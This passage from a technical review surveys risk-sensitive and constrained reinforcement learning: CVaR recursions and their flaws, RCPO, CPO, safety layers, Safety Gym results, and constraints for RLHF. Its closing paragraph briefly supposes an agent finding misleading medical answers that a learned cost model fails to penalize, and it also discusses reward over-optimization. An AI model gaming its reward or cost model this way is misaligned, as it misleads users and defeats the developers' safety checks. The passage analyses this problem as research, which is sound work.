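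Their remedy starts by training on all runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, it generates difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often and reweights the results to correct for this. It beat Tamar's method on both CVaR and mean return in the maze, a driving simulation and a server allocation task. It requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often harder elsewhere.

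### Risk as a worst case

Risk and model error are separate problems, but CVaR connects them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, with Mannor among the co-authors, imagine an adversary that multiplies the transition probability at each step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$. The results must still be valid probabilities, and the product of the factors along any run may not exceed $1/\alpha$. They prove that

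$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le 1/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[R]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average under the altered probabilities. The proof multiplies the factors together, so that each complete run has a single weight between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and these weights average 1. The most damaging choice gives the full weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs and zero to the rest, and the average is then the CVaR. For the robot with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can raise the crash probability tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, and the expected return falls to 0 as before.

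The equality holds in general only if the factor at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far. Chow and colleagues write it as depending only on the current and next states, which isn't always enough to tell whether a run already belongs to the worst tenth.

This adversary has to divide a budget over the run, unlike the adversary in a rectangular robust MDP. Chow and colleagues compare this budget to the limit on deviations in "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice".

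They also proposed a recursion that adds the risk level $y$ to the state. In terms of rewards, it is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big) \right]$$

The factors $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average 1. If the adversary makes a next state twice as likely, the agent continues from there at twice the risk level, so a larger share of what follows counts as bad luck. Since $y$ is continuous, the algorithm computes $V$ at a finite set of levels (21 in the experiment) and interpolates between them.

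Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles, then moved obstacles at random to simulate map errors. The policy that optimized the average outcome failed in over 120 of 400 runs. A policy that optimized for the worst 11% of outcomes failed in 5, and the cost of its successful trips was about 4% higher.

### The error in the recursion

Chow and colleagues believed that their recursion found the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved otherwise. The true problem is to choose a policy and then let the adversary distribute the risk. The recursion reverses the order, so the agent can choose its actions after seeing the distribution. In general,

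$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi} \;\le\; \min_{\xi} \max_{\pi}$$

and the two sides can differ.

Their counterexample has a single decision and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Taking 0 gives a CVaR of 0. The gamble gives a CVaR of −14, the average over the worst half of outcomes, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

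Let $\zeta$ be the weight that the adversary puts on state 1. The gamble then scores the larger of $10 - 60\zeta$ and $90\zeta - 50$, and taking 0 scores $10 - 10\zeta$. If the agent commits first, the adversary can choose $\zeta = 0.4$ against the gamble or $\zeta = 1$ against taking 0. If the adversary must move first, its best choice is $\zeta = 0.6$, where both actions score 4. The recursion therefore gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve, and because the actions tie, it could return the gamble. A finer grid can't fix this, because the example involves no rounding.

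An error in this direction is a problem for a safety method because it makes the worst outcomes look better than they are. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that relied on the result, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They thank Yinlam Chow, the 2015 paper's first author, for comments that inspired their work.

The recursion is still exact for a fixed policy, because there is no maximum over policies to swap, so it can still measure the CVaR of a policy found by other means. The link between CVaR and the adversary's budget also still holds. The obstacle results remain valid because they came from running the policies. Methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected.

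Hau and colleagues also found that a similar recursion does work for value at risk, which is the quantile $q_\alpha$. There the minimum over risk distributions becomes a maximum, and two maxima can be taken in either order. Derman later co-wrote "Q-learning for Quantile MDPs", which turns such a recursion into a learning algorithm. But the quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. At the 10% level, the robot's fast route gets the full score of 10, because only 5% of trips crash.

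### A recursion based on the shortfall

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) returned to accumulated reward in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. Derman and Delage are co-authors, but Mannor is not. The paper starts from Bäuerle and Ott's method, which slows learning by giving the agent no reward until the end. The only bounded solution to that method's recursion is also useless, because it is zero everywhere.

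The new version rewards progress at each step. Let $z$ be the agent's position relative to a target, so that $z = -10$ means it is 10 short, and let $z^- = \max(-z, 0)$ be the shortfall. The recursion is

$$\bar{v}(s,z) = \max_a \left\{ z^- - (z + r(s,a))^- + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar{v}\left(s',\, \frac{z + r(s,a)}{\gamma}\right) \right\}$$

The first two terms are the reduction in the shortfall. An agent that is 10 short of the target and earns 3 scores 3, while one that is 2 ahead and loses 5 ends up 3 short and scores −3. Gains beyond the target score nothing. Muni and colleagues proved that the recursion converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess. A final search over starting values of $z$ gives the best CVaR for any chosen $\alpha$.

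A computer still has to round $z$ to a grid. If the spacing is $\Delta$, the error in the CVaR is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 380 times the spacing, so a useful guarantee for rare risks requires a very fine grid. If no reward is positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, rounding $z$ down gives a value that the resulting policy is certain to reach or exceed. This improves on the 2015 recursion, which could overstate the result. Muni and colleagues also proved that a version that learns without a model converges, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

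In the experiments, a robot crossed a small map with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot increasingly chose a longer route and entered fewer craters. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the model, except around $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The experiments covered only small problems that fit in a table, and they compared the method with an agent that ignores risk, not with other CVaR methods. Discounting also makes a late crater count for less than an early one, which may not suit a designer who wants to avoid any crash.

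### Imitating people who care about risk

The dependence on past rewards also matters in imitation learning, which Muni, Derman and colleagues present as a central approach to AI alignment. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, they question two of its usual assumptions: that human experts maximize expected return, and that they act on the current state alone. Behavioural economists have found that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience. Muni and colleagues show that standard imitation methods can't capture all the policies that are optimal for such experts.

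Suppose an expert faces the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a coin toss, and takes the toss after earning 0 but takes the sure 4 after earning 20. An imitator that sees only the current state would learn to toss the coin half the time in both cases. It would match the expert's average behaviour but not the way the expert's choice depends on past earnings.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes a similar argument and proposes a model in which people's choices depend on the reward collected so far. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) also uses policies that depend on past reward, and credits Mannor and Tsitsiklis's 2011 paper with stressing their importance for mean-variance problems.

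## Keeping costs below a limit

With a 3% cap on crashes, the delivery robot did best by taking the fast route on 60% of trips. You can calculate this by hand because there are only two routes. A neural-network policy has thousands of adjustable parameters, so the usual approach is to subtract a penalty for breaking the limit from the agent's reward and train the agent to maximize the result.

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $\alpha$ the limit. The constrained MDP is then

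$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \alpha$$

A designer can also cap another statistic, such as the CVaR of the cost. The Lagrangian form replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \left[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - \alpha \right) \right]$$

The robot's fast route earns 1 more than the safe one and adds 0.05 crashes, so the two routes tie when the penalty per crash, $\lambda$, is 20. With a lower penalty the robot always takes the fast route, and with a higher one it always takes the safe route. At 20, every mix of the two routes scores 8.6. This is also the best return within the limit, but the penalty doesn't single out the 60% mix that achieves it.

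### Learning the price

Many designers simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, and find its size by trial and error for each new task. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, RCPO, that learns the price during training. It makes three kinds of update at different speeds. The fastest trains a critic, a network that estimates the future sum of the penalized reward

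$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

where $c$ is the cost of one step. A policy gradient then changes the policy, more slowly, to raise the critic's estimate. The slowest update changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \eta \left( J_C(\pi) - \alpha \right)\right\}$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The step size $\eta$ is small, so the policy can adapt to each weight before the weight changes much.

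RCPO also handles costs that a critic can't learn directly, such as the average torque over a run or the probability of a crash. It trains the policy with a penalty based on the discounted sum of the step costs, which a critic can learn, and adjusts the penalty's weight using the real cost measured over whole runs.

Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost is also within it. When the limit is on torque, applying no torque is one such minimum, but a neural network may have others that are hard to check. If the assumption fails, the final policy can break the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best return or rule out violations during training. The proof follows Vivek Borkar's theory of algorithms that run at several speeds, and closely resembles a 2016 proof by L.A. Prashanth and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh.

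The main experiments used six simulated robots, with average torque capped at 25% to protect their motors. The table compares RCPO to training with no penalty and to training with the best fixed penalty, out of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, that kept the robot within the limit. Each entry gives torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
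| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | None | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

RCPO met the limit for three of the six robots and narrowly missed it for the others. It did very well on Swimmer, where the only fixed penalty that met the limit left almost no reward. It did badly on Walker, where the robot stayed within the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with RCPO. The fixed penalties were very far apart, so a designer who tried a few values between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have matched RCPO on some robots.

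*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that when the penalty weight adjusts slowly, many policies may also break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. It uses a method from control engineering to adjust the weight based on the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as the violations accumulated so far.

### Limiting each update or each action

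Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit. Tamar, by then at Berkeley, was a co-author. Their method, CPO, chooses each new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le \alpha, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

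The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings than the old policy's average in state $s$, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The expectations use states that the old policy visited and actions from the new one. The first constraint limits the new policy's cost, as predicted from the old policy's data. This prediction is accurate only when the two policies are similar, so the second constraint limits $\bar{D}_{KL}$, which measures how much the action probabilities change.

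Even an exact solution can overshoot the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \alpha + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, which is a weak guarantee. In practice, CPO solves an approximate version of the problem, and if the policy has gone too far over the limit, it takes a step that only reduces the cost.

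In tests of constrained policy optimization (CPO), simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the cost near the limit, while a method that slowly learned how heavily to penalize cost often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. CPO takes the idea of restricting each update to a "trust region" from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), published by John Schulman and colleagues in 2015, and its bound extends 2002 work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The CPO paper cites no work by Mannor.

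A limit on expected cost isn't enough for a datacenter whose temperature must never pass a threshold. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead corrected individual actions. All of Dalal's co-authors were at DeepMind. Before training, a neural network $g$ learns how the action affects a safety measurement $\bar{c}$, such as temperature:

$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

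If the policy proposes an action $\mu(s)$ that would take the measurement above its cap $C$, a "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action that the linear model predicts to be safe:

$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda^* g(s), \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu(s) + \bar{c}(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right\}$$

Suppose the temperature is 68 degrees, the cap is 70, and each unit of action adds 2 degrees. If the policy proposes an action of 3, the predicted temperature is 74 degrees. Then $\lambda^* = (6 + 68 - 70)/4 = 1$, the corrected action is 1, and the predicted temperature is exactly 70 degrees.

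Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundary. The layer prevented every violation in all ten runs of each task, whereas adding penalties to the reward still allowed many. The agent also learned faster because it no longer ended episodes by crashing.

This record excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions that supplied the data for $g$, some of which may have ended at the boundary. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and it accounts for only the next step. A spaceship can't stop instantly, so the layer had to start correcting slightly before the wall. This approach suits systems where danger can be detected just before it arrives, and is much less useful when an action has harmful effects many steps later. Tu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had proposed a similar layer in 2017,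 but an expert had to write its constraints by hand. Like the CPO paper, this one cites nothing by Mannor.

### What the benchmarks found

In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used its 18 constrained tasks to compare CPO with simple Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of PPO, another widely used policy gradient method. In the table, 1 is the level that PPO reached when it ignored the limit, and a violation of 0 means that the policy met the limit.

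| Method | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

The simple methods kept costs below the limit far better than CPO did, contradicting the 2017 result. Bias against CPO seems an unlikely explanation, since Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had given CPO an extra safety margin in 2017.

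The multiplier methods lost a lot of return by keeping costs down. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier stayed within the cost limit but had a normalized return of 0.0. Neither approach would suit a designer who needs both a good return and costs below the limit.

Later tests mostly support the finding that CPO violates cost limits. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO broke the limit in all four tasks for which the paper reports this comparison, although it had the highest return in two. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a newer benchmark, includes seven tasks in which several agents jointly control a robot under a speed limit. A Lagrangian method had lower costs than a multi-agent version of CPO on six of them. But the benchmark's overall results are mixed, because second-order methods, the family that includes CPO, did better on navigation tasks with stricter safety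 demands.

### Violations that cancel out

An agent that starts without a model can't know in advance which policies break the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied how much violation this causes over $K$ episodes. They measured it in two ways:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+ = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left\{0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - \alpha\right\}, \qquad \mathrm{Reg} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( J_C(\pi_k) - \alpha \right)$$

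In the second sum, a cautious episode can cancel out a dangerous one. Suppose the delivery robot uses the fast route for 600 days and the safe route for 400. Its signed total is 600 × 0.02 − 400 × 0.03 = 0, but its strict total is 600 × 0.02 = 12. The robot meets the limit on average, even though its policy exceeds the limit on 600 days.

A multiplier method can easily produce this pattern. If the robot always takes the route that is better under the current multiplier, the multiplier rises by $0.02\eta$ a day until it passes 20. The robot then switches to the safe route, and the multiplier falls by $0.03\eta$ a day until the robot switches back. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route on 60% of days, as it should, but no single day's policy is the 60% mix.

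Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two of them keep a range of models that fit the data so far and plan as if the most favourable were true, the opposite of a robust MDP. For these, both the strict violation and the corresponding loss of performance are at most of order

$$\sqrt{S\,\mathcal{N} H^4 K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $\mathcal{N}$ counts transitions with non-zero probability and $H$ is the length of an episode. The total keeps growing, but the bound on the average violation per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

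The other two algorithms use multipliers and need less computation at each step. Their bounds also grow with $\sqrt{K}$, but apply only to the signed total, and Efroni and colleagues left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. They name RCPO as a reason to study multipliers, but their analysis doesn't directly apply to it because it covers only problems small enough to represent in a table.

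Averaging all the policies seen during training would solve the robot's problem, but an engineer would have to store every network and pick one at random for each run. Ted Moskovitz, Zahavy and colleagues looked for a way to make the last policy good by itself in *ReLOAD* (2023). The price and the policy both use "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from the latest change. If $g_k = J_C(\pi_k) - \alpha$ is the current violation, the simplest version for the price is

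$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\left(2g_k - g_{k-1}\right)\right\}$$

If the violation falls from 0.02 to 0.01, an ordinary update would raise the Lagrange multiplier by $0.01\eta$, but this one leaves it unchanged. The multiplier stops rising before the violation ends, which damps the swings. The policy also has to change in small steps, since a robot that jumped between routes would keep oscillating.

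*ReLOAD* proves that, with a small enough step size, the final policy and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ converge together to the optimum. Finding the right $\lambda$ and then training an ordinary agent with it isn't enough, because the two routes tie at $\lambda = 20$ and the agent could settle on either one or any mix of them. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

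### Limits when the model is wrong

A crash limit that holds at a crash probability of 0.05 can fail badly at 0.15. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, combined the limit with an uncertainty set $\mathfrak{M}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J_R(\pi, m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J_C(\pi, m) \le \alpha$$

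The model that gives the lowest return can differ from the one that gives the highest cost. The weight on the cost penalty increases whenever the estimated worst-case cost is above the limit, even if the agent behaves safely in the ordinary simulator.

For each task, they trained agents in three altered simulators, which changed properties such as the mass of a pole or the length of a leg, and tested them in nine or ten others. Agents that ignored model error exceeded the cost limit by an average of 0.18 with one base algorithm and 0.19 with another. Making only the return robust barely helped (0.17 and 0.19). Making both the return and the cost robust cut the overshoot to 0.10 for each algorithm and raised the average return.

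These are clear improvements, but an overshoot of 0.10 is still large because the limit was only 0.1 or 0.115 in four of the six tasks. On one walking task, the robust agents stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues call overly conservative. The study draws on earlier joint work by adapting RCPO for its non-robust baselines and using results from Tamar, Mannor and Xu's 2014 paper in its convergence argument.

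Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. They proved that strong duality, which multiplier methods rely on, can fail when both return and cost are worst cases. Strong duality means that the Lagrangian problem has the same value as the original one. It holds for ordinary constrained MDPs under mild conditions, as in the robot's 8.6.

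A machine that needs inspections can illustrate their counterexample, which has two states and two actions. At each step, the machine either keeps working or requests an inspection, which it gets with some probability between 0.2 and 1. After an inspection, it returns to work. The designer wants to maximize working time, but at least 1/12 of all time must go to inspections.

Guaranteed working time is set by the case where every inspection request succeeds, and guaranteed inspection time by the case where only one in five does. The best policy requests an inspection on about 45% of working steps, which guarantees exactly 1/12 of the time for inspections and 68.75% for work. The Lagrangian problem has a value of 75%, but no policy of this kind can guarantee that much working time within the limit. For every value of the Lagrange multiplier, either never requesting an inspection or always requesting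 one scores better than the 45% policy, so a method that finds the best policy for each multiplier will never find the 45% policy.

The failure depends on which policies the designer allows. If the machine could toss a coin once at the start and follow one of the two extreme policies for the whole run, it would achieve the 75% on average. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a different class of policies. Ma and colleagues also say that a duality gap doesn't rule out convergence by a multiplier method, so the gap doesn't invalidate Mankowitz's experimental gains.

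Their own algorithm uses no multiplier. It adapts an earlier method that improves the return while the policy is within the limit and otherwise reduces the violation. The new algorithm converges to a nearly optimal policy under certain conditions, but they tested it only on a grid world and a simple car-on-a-hill problem.

### Constraints for language models

Later in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to language models. Developers often train these models to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton's finding that optimizing too much for an imperfect reward model's score can eventually lower quality, as measured by a more reliable standard.

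*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented and described Moskovitz's method. A developer first trains a model to maximize the reward model's score and tracks its quality with a better "gold" measure. The score at which quality stops improving becomes the target. In a second run, the objective is to keep the model as close as possible to its original behaviour, with the target score as a constraint enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. The usual approach is to maximize the score and penalize the model for changing too much.

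This method works only if the developer has a trustworthy gold measure for at least long enough to find the target. The right target could also change with the model or the questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends checking the final system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### Who specifies the cost

All these methods need someone to specify the cost and the limit. RCPO can cap torque only because an engineer identified torque as a cause of motor wear, and Dalal's layer needs a sensor for each danger. A robot that obeyed its torque limit could still knock over a child if no one had specified a limit for collisions.

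Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that constraints are just "moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They argue that developers can learn costs from human judgments, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

That seems plausible for collisions, which a sensor can usually detect. It is less convincing for another of their examples, a system that should not give misleading answers about medical emergencies. The cost there would probably come from a learned model, and an agent could find misleading answers that this model fails to penalize.
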